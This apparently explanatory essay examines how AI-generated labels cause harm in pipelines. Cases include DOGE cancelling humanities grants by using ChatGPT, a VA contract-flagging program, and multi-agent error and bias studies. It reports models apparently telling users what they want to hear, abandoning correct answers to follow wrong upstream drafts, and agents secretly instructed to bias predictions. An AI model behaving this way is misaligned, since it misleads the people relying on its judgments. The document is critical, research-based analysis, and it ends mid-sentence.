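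Applying one rule to all flagged claims is also too crude. If a wrongful payment costs the amount of the claim and a wrongful refusal costs a fixed €150, the company should refuse flagged claims above €75 and pay the smaller ones. A rule that uses only the "ineligible" field cannot separate large claims from small ones, even though the amount is in the next field on the form.

### A category without a definition

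It is hard to establish whether a flag was right when the model was given no definition of the category. In spring 2025, two US officials helped cancel more than 1,400 research and museum grants using a category they had not defined for the model that applied it.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). President Trump had ordered federal agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and NEH staff had rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low in promoting it, or as "N/A". Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body, then took over the review. Court papers from the resulting lawsuit document what they did in unusual detail. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) sets out the grantees' side and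 cites the exhibits.

One of the two, Justin Fox, took the 1,162 grants that staff had rated "N/A" and pasted each description into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and required an answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No". He did not define DEI or check how ChatGPT interpreted it. The descriptions were short summaries from a spreadsheet, and neither official read the grant applications.

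The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and cooling system. Asked whether the grant related to DEI, ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that better preservation would help the museum give "greater access to diverse audiences", according to Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*. Fox copied such answers into a spreadsheet with a column headed "Yes/No DEI?", and DOGE sent termination notices from that list. The museum had already begun the work, and recovered about 70% of the award through a clause in the grant agreement.

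The labels were inconsistent as well as broad. ChatGPT assessed eleven grants for heating and cooling equipment and flagged two. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), lists many other examples. ChatGPT's label was "Yes" for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome. It was also "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' wartime experiences, but "No" for a project in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would read war literature. The last two labels look like a clear case of differential error, in which the veterans' ethnicity apparently decided the label.

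Nobody can calculate ChatGPT's specificity on this task, though, because the people involved meant different things by DEI. Fox testified that a grant about any particular ethnicity, culture, race, gender or religion counted. By that standard, ChatGPT was right to flag a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black citizens during Reconstruction. NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, associated DEI with advancing a social or political point of view, and thought the label was wrong. The prompt added another meaning, since "relate at all to" covers much more than the "promoting" that NEH staff had looked for. The label was a mistake under all these definitions only in cases such as the heating system. A definition would have allowed someone to test the labels before using them, though it would not have made the policy sound.

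The final spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI. That figure combines ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings. Fox changed every staff rating of low, medium or high to "Yes", so a grant that staff had thought barely relevant looked the same as one they had thought central. Another 400 or so grants had no DEI flag from either source. If those are the ones for which ChatGPT answered "No", it answered "Yes" for about 760 of the 1,162, or two in three. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what its user wanted and supplied reasons to fit. That may explain some of the answers, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT answered "No" for a third of the list.

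A correct label would seldom have saved a grant. DOGE presumed that the unflagged grants were wasteful too, and cancelled them unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. Every grant labelled "Yes" was cancelled, as were about nine in ten of those labelled "No". The roughly 40 that survived were mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington. The labels provided a reason for each cancellation, but the main cause was the decision to clear out the previous administration's grants.

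Collins (2026) reported in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* that government lawyers defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce discretionary spending. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". McMahon noted that neither Fox nor the government could name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reasoning.

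### A document cut short

Even a clear category doesn't help if the agent doesn't receive the part of the document needed to apply it. In the same month that Fox was sorting grants, another DOGE employee, the software engineer Sahil Lavingia, wrote a program to find dispensable contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former soldiers. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review all their contracts, and Lavingia finished a first version of the program on his second day. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the program had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

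The program ran each contract through older OpenAI models twice, first to extract the contract number, value and similar details, and then to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. Both times, the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use a model the VA already had a contract for.

When a fact is missing, the label depends on which answer the instructions treat as the default. The prompt told the model to label a contract "munchable" if it did not directly support patient care, so a contract needed evidence of that support in its opening pages to avoid the label. In one case the model found none of the requested details and filled every field with "not found". It still labelled the contract munchable, on the grounds that there was no evidence of essential medical work. The contract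 was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that nurses use to move patients, and its text described the lifts as critical safety devices. The prompt also told the model to flag DEI contracts, again without a definition, but here the default was not to flag, and the model flagged very few. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about DEI is unlikely to appear in a contract's first pages. Giving the model only those pages could therefore cause it both to label contracts munchable wrongly and to miss DEI contracts.

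The form had no option for "cannot tell". A rule that withheld judgment whenever the first pass came back empty would have caught the error on the ceiling lifts without a better model. Lavingia's revisions instead pushed the model to flag more contracts. He recalled that a colleague had probably found an earlier version not aggressive enough. ProPublica found corrections in the prompt only for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts, an approach that treats wrong flags as if they did no harm.

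The model also made errors in the first pass, valuing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. Accurate figures were available in a public database.

The effect of these labels on the VA's decisions is much less clear than in the grants case. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that at least two dozen of them had been cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA says it has cancelled nearly 600 of its 76,000 contracts. If officials had chosen those 600 at random, about 16 would have been flagged contracts. Two dozen is not far above that, but the true number may be higher because the VA has not published a full account of its cancellations.

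The department stands by the exercise. Its press secretary said VA employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each contract several times before it is canceled or shrunk. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the errors in the contract values and that no contract ended without human review. He also said he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its output.

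### One word as a stand-in

In 2025, when US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 officers quickly, it had a fairly clear definition of who qualified for shorter training. Recruits who already worked in law enforcement took four weeks of online training, and everyone else took an eight-week course at an academy, with classes in immigration law, firearms and fitness. An AI tool read the résumés to sort recruits into these groups. According to two unnamed officials quoted in NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the tool flagged anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

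The officials said that the tool gave most new applicants the law enforcement label, though many had no police experience, and that the mistake sent recruits to field offices without proper training. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, called the error a "technological snag" and said it had quickly fixed it. It said the error affected about 200 hires, who then went to the academy for the full course, and that none of them took on enforcement duties without suitable training. NBC News does not report how many recruits the tool processed, so the error rate cannot be calculated from either account.

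The report also does not state what kind of AI the tool used. A simple keyword search could have made the same mistake, and a current language model would probably not confuse a compliance officer with a police officer unless its instructions led it to. The case is better evidence of how a pipeline handles a bad label than of how often language models produce one.

Wrongly excusing a recruit from the academy was much worse than sending an experienced officer there by mistake. The officer would lose some weeks, but the recruit would miss the in-person teaching on firearms and the law. If wrongly excusing a recruit is ten times as bad as requiring an unnecessary course, then under the cost rule ICE should excuse flagged recruits only if more than ten in every eleven flags are right. Otherwise, the academy is the sensible default. ICE discovered the error more than a month into the hiring drive,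 and its staff then began checking new hires' résumés by hand.

### A defect with nowhere to go

An agent can also notice what matters and still return a label that leaves it out. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The chatbot keeps a cart, answers menu questions and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. To test it, the developers ran simulated conversations, or rounds, of five to nine customer messages. A second language model, the judge, read each transcript.

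The judge could pass or fail a conversation on three points: whether the chatbot had understood the customer's intent, whether it had kept to the brand's tone of voice, and whether it had personalised the service. It could also write a note about any suspected bug. A separate release gate produced the verdict that could actually block a faulty version. Over 220 rounds, the judge wrote notes on 125. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword and compared them with the scores and with the gate:

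| Subject of the note | Notes | Scored as a "brand voice" problem | Stopped by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and similar safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone of voice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **125** | **121** | **0** |

The judge filed 113 of the 114 notes about confirmation or the cart under "brand voice". It had no category for a chatbot that mishandles an order, and "brand voice" was the loosest of its three categories. In one scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy mid-conversation and then asks the chatbot to confirm the order anyway. A safe reply depends on whether there is dairy in the cart. The judge labeled that scenario "brand voice", so a developer who sorted the log by category would have passed it to whoever writes the chatbot's greetings.

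The missing category made the records inaccurate, but the zeros in the last column were there because the gate did not use the judge's scores or notes. It failed a round only if the chatbot crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule, so even perfect categories would not have changed which rounds passed. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the chatbot had not responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the chatbot had responded and the judge had written a note.

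In one batch of 100 rounds, the gate stopped none, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 separate defects. Across all batches, they identified 30 recurring problems. Half of these concerned the cart, safeguards, recovery from a misunderstanding or safety, and the judge had no category for any of those areas.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but they have not tested this, and the judge's notes may not be reliable enough to block a release. Two people independently read a sample of 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output, and one found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9. The judge had flagged a possible bug in 57% of its rounds. If the samples are comparable, most of its notes concerned rounds in which neither reader saw anything wrong. The readers also missed things, since seven of their eight disagreements were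 real defects that one of them had overlooked. Still, a gate that acted on every note would stop more than half of all rounds, and whether that is worthwhile again depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

The study covers one chatbot, and its simulated customers raised difficult situations more often than real customers would, so the percentages will differ elsewhere. But designers of any pipeline can easily add a field that no later step reads, and testing the judge alone would not reveal the mistake. In the expense example, the agent might write "conference rate, see note" in a comments field, and the payment rule would still hold the money because it checks only for "yes".

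### A reviewer between label and action

Organisations usually respond to concerns about wrong labels as the VA did, by saying that a person makes the final decision. The cost table above also included a clerk who is always right. How close real reviewers come to that depends partly on how much the label sways them.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested in 2025 how AI recommendations affect hiring decisions, using 528 people who screened job applicants for 16 occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the résumés and used names and memberships to suggest that a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants worked alone or with recommendations from a simulated AI, which in some conditions favoured one group. Alone, or with an unbiased AI, they chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured the same candidates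 as the AI up to 90% of the time.

The 90% figure is a maximum, not an average, and the AI was simulated, although the researchers based the strength of its bias on estimates from real systems. Participants showed no overall preference when they worked alone, so the preference in their choices with the AI came from its recommendations. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed the bias in some circumstances. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but most of the bias's effect remained.

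In the expense example, a clerk who upheld 90% of the wrong flags would leave 405 of the 450 valid claims unpaid, and the company would have spent €27,000 on checking. A clerk who sees only flagged claims will never find the 100 ineligible claims the agent passed.

In the documented cases, reviewers faced other obstacles. NEH's acting chairman was not swayed by the labels. He wrote to Fox that many of the projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI" and asked DOGE to spare any grant whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI. But he did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he acknowledged in the same email that the decision was not his. Fox and his colleague rejected the request. The notices went out under the chairman's name, with a signature that DOGE staff had typed.

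At the VA, staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both accounts date from before Lavingia's program, so they describe the VA's earlier practice, not its review of his list. Even a reviewer with independent judgment will find it hard to overturn a label with a few hours and 255 characters. At ICE, by contrast, staff went back to the résumés and had the authority to change a recruit's training, which corrected the error, according to the department.

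Human review can stop a wrong label from becoming a wrong decision, but its effect depends on how it is set up. Review is a real check when the reviewer sees the original document, forms a view before seeing the label, and can overrule it. It adds little when the reviewer reads a one-line rationale and approves a list. The rate at which reviewers overturn labels is a useful sign of whether review is working, provided that a sample of live decisions shows how often labels should be overturned.

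### When the law treats the label as the decision

Courts have begun to consider more than who formally makes a decision. The leading European case concerns SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which sells banks scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A bank turned down a loan applicant with a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

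On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The score therefore falls under Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which generally forbids purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has given explicit consent. The court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank could not explain how the score was calculated.

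The judgment concerned a numerical score, but its reasoning extends naturally to labels. If a firm uses a language model to read CVs and sells employers a label of "suitable" or "unsuitable" for each applicant, and employers nearly always follow the label, the firm might legally be taking the decision itself. The court set no percentage for "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. An employer whose recruiters behaved like the most compliant participants in the hiring experiment would have trouble showing that the recruiters decided independently.

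The grants ruling of 7 May 2026 reached a similar conclusion under the US Constitution. The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon answered that "ChatGPT was the Government’s chosen instrument for purposes of this project". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the labels were the government's own. She held that the cancellations violated the guarantees of free speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She permanently barred the government from enforcing them.

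McMahon treated the more absurd labels as evidence that nobody had checked ChatGPT's reasoning, but she found it equally unlawful to cancel a grant that did concern a disfavoured subject. A better model or a careful definition of DEI would have spared the heating system's grant, but the constitutional violation would have remained. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

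## What happens to an error over several stages

Many pipelines have several agents between a label and the decision. For example, one agent extracts the facts, another classifies the claim, and others summarise and check the result. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three possible outcomes: an early error can pass through all the later agents, a later agent can correct it, or a later agent can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Which outcome is most common depends largely on what information the later agents can see.

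### When each stage sees only the last label

Suppose the expense agent writes its verdict as a sentence, and a second agent, which never sees the receipt, turns the sentence into a code for the payment system. The second agent codes 95% of verdicts correctly, whichever verdict it receives. Measured against the first agent's label, its sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.95. A truly ineligible claim ends up flagged if both agents get it right, or if the first misses it and the second happens to reverse the mistake:

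sensitivity of the chain = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

By the same reasoning, the chain passes an eligible claim with probability

specificity of the chain = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If each agent's confusion matrix is written as rates, with a row for each input category and a column for each output label, multiplying the two matrices gives the rates for the whole chain. The same rule holds for any number of stages and categories. With two categories, Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) can be multiplied directly, because it is the determinant of the matrix and determinants multiply. The chain's J is therefore 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.765, which matches the value calculated from the chain's own rates, 0.86 + 0.905 − 1.

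Here is what happens to the 10,000 claims as more stages of the same quality follow the first agent:

| Stages after the first agent | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Apparent rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 13.5% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.905 | 0.765 | 17.2% | 50.1% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 37.3% | 17.2% |

One extra stage that is right 19 times out of 20 leaves only half the flags correct. A very long chain would flag half of all claims, regardless of what was on the receipts. Since J is at most 1, a chain of this kind cannot have a higher J than its worst stage. Software that copies a field has a J of 1, which is a good reason to pass labels along in fields rather than have another agent paraphrase them.

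The multiplication assumes that the second agent's mistakes depend only on the label it receives. That is reasonable for an agent that sees only the label, but the assumption fails when a later agent can also see the claim itself.

### When a later stage sees the source

Suppose instead that the second agent rereads the receipts behind the 1,350 flagged claims and can remove flags. Its sensitivity and specificity are again 0.95, this time measured against the true status of each claim. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, it keeps 855 of the 900 correct flags and only about 22 of the 450 wrong ones, so precision rises to 97%. But if it misreads the same foreign receipts as the first agent, it keeps all 450 wrong flags and removes 45 correct ones, so precision falls to 65.5%.

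More generally, a stage that can change answers will repair some of the wrong ones and spoil some of the right ones:

errors after = errors before × (1 − repair rate) + correct answers before × harm rate

The first agent mislabels 550 claims and gets 9,450 right, so a second agent that rechecks all 10,000 will reduce the number of errors only if its repair rate is more than 17 times its harm rate. If the first agent were wrong half the time, the repair rate would only have to exceed the harm rate, so a reviewer that improves a weak agent's work can add errors to a stronger agent's.

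### Planted errors in financial reports

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tested a chain of four agents on 140 questions about company accounts. A researcher extracted figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each later agent saw only the text from the one before it. After the researcher had finished, a script altered 346 figures, changing amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points.

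Singh and Pawar illustrate the danger with an example in which a researcher agent reports Boeing's cost of goods as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses that figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. Planted errors became harder to detect at each stage. When GPT-4o checked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, it detected 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

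Some of that decline may be harmless, because nobody can detect an error that a later agent has dropped. In a separate experiment with Gemini agents and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors were still present in the final report.

That experiment also tested a simple program that compares numbers with reference figures. When the program ran after every handoff, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. But the final check could only report errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. They did not test a final check that sends the report back for revision, which might do much better.

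The paper describes the chain as a Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. An error starts in a raw fact, passes into a derived figure and then a narrative, and finally becomes invisible. An error's chances of escaping each of the three checks were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If the checks were independent, 10.6% of errors would escape all three, but 23.1% did. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%, so nearly everything that got past the first check got past the others as well. Number formats are a likely reason, because a program that fails to match "$71.2 billion" with "71.2B" at one handoff will probably fail at the next.

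In 87 of 266 interventions, the program removed the wrong number but the next agent did not replace it with the right one.

### Chains that can look back

Later agents reduced errors in *Hallucination Cascade* by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026). The researchers planted no errors in their main experiment. Two or three agents in turn answered questions on ten topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire, and each saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less support from reference facts and a language-model judge. The average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last over 250 three-agent runs, and from 0.413 to 0.345 over another 250 runs with two agents.

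At each handoff, the next agent corrected 35.2% of the claims the researchers tracked, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. It deleted most of the rest. The handoffs also damaged true statements, and factual accuracy in the three-agent runs fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in these runs and Llama 3 always went third. Llama 3 may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 in any position. But Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders, and GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last and 0.42 when it went first. Seeing earlier answers therefore seems to have helped, at least by this measure.

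Scores from a language-model judge can mislead when agents discuss one another's mistakes. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examines a study in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent had instructions to give the wrong destination. The judge counted agents' reports of the error as hallucinations, which makes a chain that catches errors look like one that spreads them.

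Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they have an answer key. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, used 673 of them, on programming, logic and school-style exams. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing the proposal, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak ran eight combinations of three models and compared the answer at every stage with the key:

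| Model | Role | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| Claude Sonnet | Critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o | Executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |

These figures seem to be percentages of all questions, not just of wrong answers. On the exam questions, GPT-4o was wrong about 40% of the time as planner, but a chain that continued with Claude and Gemini was wrong only 9% of the time. That would be impossible if Claude had repaired only a tenth of the wrong answers. Repairs outnumber harm in every row. Gemini's repair rates are low partly because it often followed a planner or executor that was already right.

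Barrak also compared a simple handoff with a structured one, in which each agent's output had to follow a consistent, validated format. For three Claude agents in a row, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the handoff, perhaps the prompt or the way the software read the answers. The planner works before any handoff, and in the structured version it was wrong on only 4% of these questions, compared with 46% when Claude answered alone.

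Gemini, the strongest model, did only slightly better on the exam questions when three Gemini agents worked in sequence, answering 93.5% correctly compared with 92.4% for one agent. With the simple handoff, ending the sequence with a weaker critic made accuracy much lower. Gemini alone scored 99.2% on the programming questions, but two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o scored 71.7%, close to GPT-4o's 69.3% alone.

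### Right answers that a message overrides

An agent that has the source may still defer to an earlier agent. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, gave five models questions along with the evidence needed to answer them, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. The models answered with and without a draft from another agent. Of 2,667 answers that a model got right on its own, 297 (11.1%) became wrong when the model also saw a draft. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 reversals the researchers examined, the model had adopted the draft's wrong answer.

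Telling the model to prioritize the evidence did not reduce the overrides, and neither did describing the draft as unverified tool output. Letting the model answer before it saw the draft, a sensible precaution with human reviewers, did not help it resist a wrong draft. Step-by-step reasoning was not a reliable remedy either. In the reasoning the researchers checked, models typically cited the right evidence but still followed the wrong draft.

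The drafts also led the receiving model to correct answers on many questions it would otherwise have got wrong. For models that had the evidence, a draft changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points across all questions (95% interval −4.1 to 3.3), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points on the three tasks Gong and colleagues tested, but removing a correct one lowered it by 21 to 25 points. A filter for bad drafts must therefore be precise. On a database task where 61% of drafts were wrong, filtering raised overall accuracy if at least 66% of the discarded drafts were wrong. On a question-answering task where 13% of drafts were wrong, the threshold was 94%. As with the expense agent, high precision is hardest to reach when errors are rare.

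### Predicting the chain from its parts

Tests of individual agents can help predict what a chain will do, even when later agents can correct errors. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much four kinds of input error changed each agent's output and put the results in a matrix for each agent. They then combined the matrices along six workflows, including sequences, debates and votes.

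The predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, so the method mostly ranked the conditions correctly by vulnerability. A direct regression from the planted error to the final answer had a correlation of 0.47. The method was much less good at predicting the size of the effects, with an average error of 0.22–0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25–0.26 for the regression. A team could use the method to decide which chain to worry about, but not to calculate that chain's error rate.

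When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16–27 points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2–4 points when they put it into one agent's input. Rereading the shared input only showed the agents the error again, whereas an error in one agent's input left the others with the correct information. This suggests that, in the expense pipeline, a wrong figure in the travel policy would do more damage than one agent's misreading of it.

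### Bias in groups of agents

Differential errors can also change as agents exchange answers. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 groups of three different models. Twelve groups predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether bank customers were a high credit risk. The members discussed each case for up to five rounds until they agreed. One measure of bias was the gap in accuracy between men and women, shown here in percentage points for three of the income groups:

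| Gaps of the three members alone | Gap when agents revise in a shared discussion | Gap when each agent drafts alone first |
|---|---|---|
| 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members and the second was less biased than any of them. But the income test covered only 488 people, so a difference of two or three points comes from a handful of decisions.

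Discussion usually reduced bias slightly. Compared with a single member's, the group's accuracy gap fell by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. But in one comparison in twenty, the gap grew by at least 38% for income and 45% for credit. Gaps in precision tended to widen. Madigan and colleagues also report increases of up to tenfold, but these may be less serious than they sound, because even a small increase can multiply a tiny initial gap many times. Their advice to test the whole group is sound, since the members' own gaps did not predict which groups would get worse.

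In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed some agents to favour female or male students when predicting who would fail a course. They then measured how far the gap in predicted failure rates moved towards the favoured group. One pipeline had an agent that explained patterns in the data, an agent that made predictions, and a judge. With Gemini 3 and instructions to favour female students in maths, biasing these agents one at a time moved the gap by 10.3, 7.7 and 0.8 points. Biasing all three moved it by 36.6 points, almost twice the sum of the separate effects.

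The paper's maths results are mixed, although its abstract presents this kind of amplification as a general finding. The combined effect exceeded the sum for Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, but fell short of it for Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen. For GPT-5.4 the excess was only about 3 points, not much more than the margin of error. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that communication between agents amplified stereotypes more than threefold in some tests. Even so, these studies don't support a rule that groups amplify bias.

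Wu and colleagues had more consistent success with a check that used a conventional statistical predictor instead of a language model. The predictor did not receive the biased instructions. When its prediction matched the language model's on pass or fail, the system used the predictor's output. Otherwise, it sent the case to the judge. Compared with a pipeline that had neither the predictor nor the judge, this cut the effect of a biased prediction agent by 74% on average. The protection was weaker when the judge was also biased, as in the 36.6-point result for Gemini.

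### When labels become training data

A pipeline can also feed its labels back into itself. To save money, a company may use a large model's labels to train a small classifier instead of running the large model on every claim. It may also give an agent past labels as examples to follow. An error in the old labels then influences how the pipeline labels new claims.

Random errors may do little harm here. If the expense agent's 450 wrong flags are scattered at random, it has still passed about 95% of every kind of eligible claim. A classifier that learns the usual label for each kind would pass every eligible claim, and so outperform the agent whose labels it was trained on. But suppose all 450 wrong flags fall on a group of 600 eligible claims with foreign receipts. Three quarters of those claims are labeled "ineligible", so the classifier learns to flag all 600, which increases the number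 of wrong flags by a third.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three language models voted on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on the majority labels matched those trained on human labels, and on several measures they beat the individual models that had supplied the votes. Voting removes mistakes that only one of the three models makes but keeps those that two or three share.

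*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a language model's labels did worse than those trained on gold labels on every dataset. Both the language model and the classifiers trained on its labels were weak on the rarer categories, which in an expense pipeline would usually include the ineligible claims. Extra training data stopped helping sooner than it did with gold labels, and the classifiers' predictions varied more from one training run to the next, even when a larger model supplied the labels. An earlier paper, *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), warns that training classifiers on GPT-4's labels would magnify the model's biases.

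Human labels may not break the loop. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, cites an experiment in which showing people a model's suggestions changed the labels they gave in subjective tasks. If a company uses those labels as gold labels, the model appears more accurate than it is. Testing the small classifier against more of the agent's own labels would be worse, because whenever both wrongly flagged a foreign receipt, the classifier's answer would count as correct.

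## When many labels are wrong in the same way

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together. One model can repeat a mistake on similar items, as the expense agent does with foreign receipts, so a large batch of its labels holds less independent evidence than its size suggests. Different models can also make the same mistake on the same item, so asking a second or third model corrects fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

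### Ten thousand claims in two hundred layouts

Suppose the company's 10,000 claims use 200 receipt layouts, with 50 claims in each. If the agent misreads one claim in a layout, it will often misread others, so checking a second claim adds less than the first check did. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling measures it with the design effect:

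design effect = 1 + (items per group − 1) × correlation of errors within a group

The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect. It is how many unrelated items would give an equally precise estimate. If errors on claims with the same layout have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, and the effective number for the 10,000 claims is about 926.

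The agent mislabelled 550 of the 10,000 claims, or 5.5%. An analyst who ignored the layouts would estimate its general error rate on similar receipts at between 5.1% and 5.9%. Accounting for the layouts widens the interval to between 4.0% and 7.0%. More claims from the same 200 layouts would barely narrow the interval, because ten times as many would raise the effective number only to 992, and no number of claims could raise it above 1,000. New layouts would help much more, since 10,000 claims spread over 400 layouts would have an effective number of about 1,724.

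If the company only wants to know this year's error rate, its auditors can draw 500 claims at random from the 10,000 and ignore the layouts. But if they take a convenient batch of 500, such as one week's claims, and it contains only ten layouts, their estimate will be about as precise as one from 46 claims drawn at random.

Running the same model again on the same item adds even less than running a different model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. On one set of questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the correlation between repeated answers was close to zero. Averaging many runs therefore reduces the random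 variation around a model's usual answer but doesn't correct the error in that answer.

### Three models and one vote

Suppose the company has three models label every claim and takes the majority label. Each model is 90% accurate. If their errors are independent, the vote is wrong only when two or all three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028

The vote would mislabel 280 of the 10,000 claims, compared with 1,000 for a single model.

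Now suppose that all three models mislabel the same 6% of claims, perhaps the foreign receipts. Each model is still 90% accurate, so it gets another 4% of claims wrong. If those other errors are independent, the vote corrects most of them, leaving about 0.5% of all claims wrong. But the vote cannot correct the shared 6%, so about 6.5% of claims, or 650, stay wrong. A vote among a hundred models that all fail on the same 6% would still mislabel 600.

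Kish's formula also works for a panel of models:

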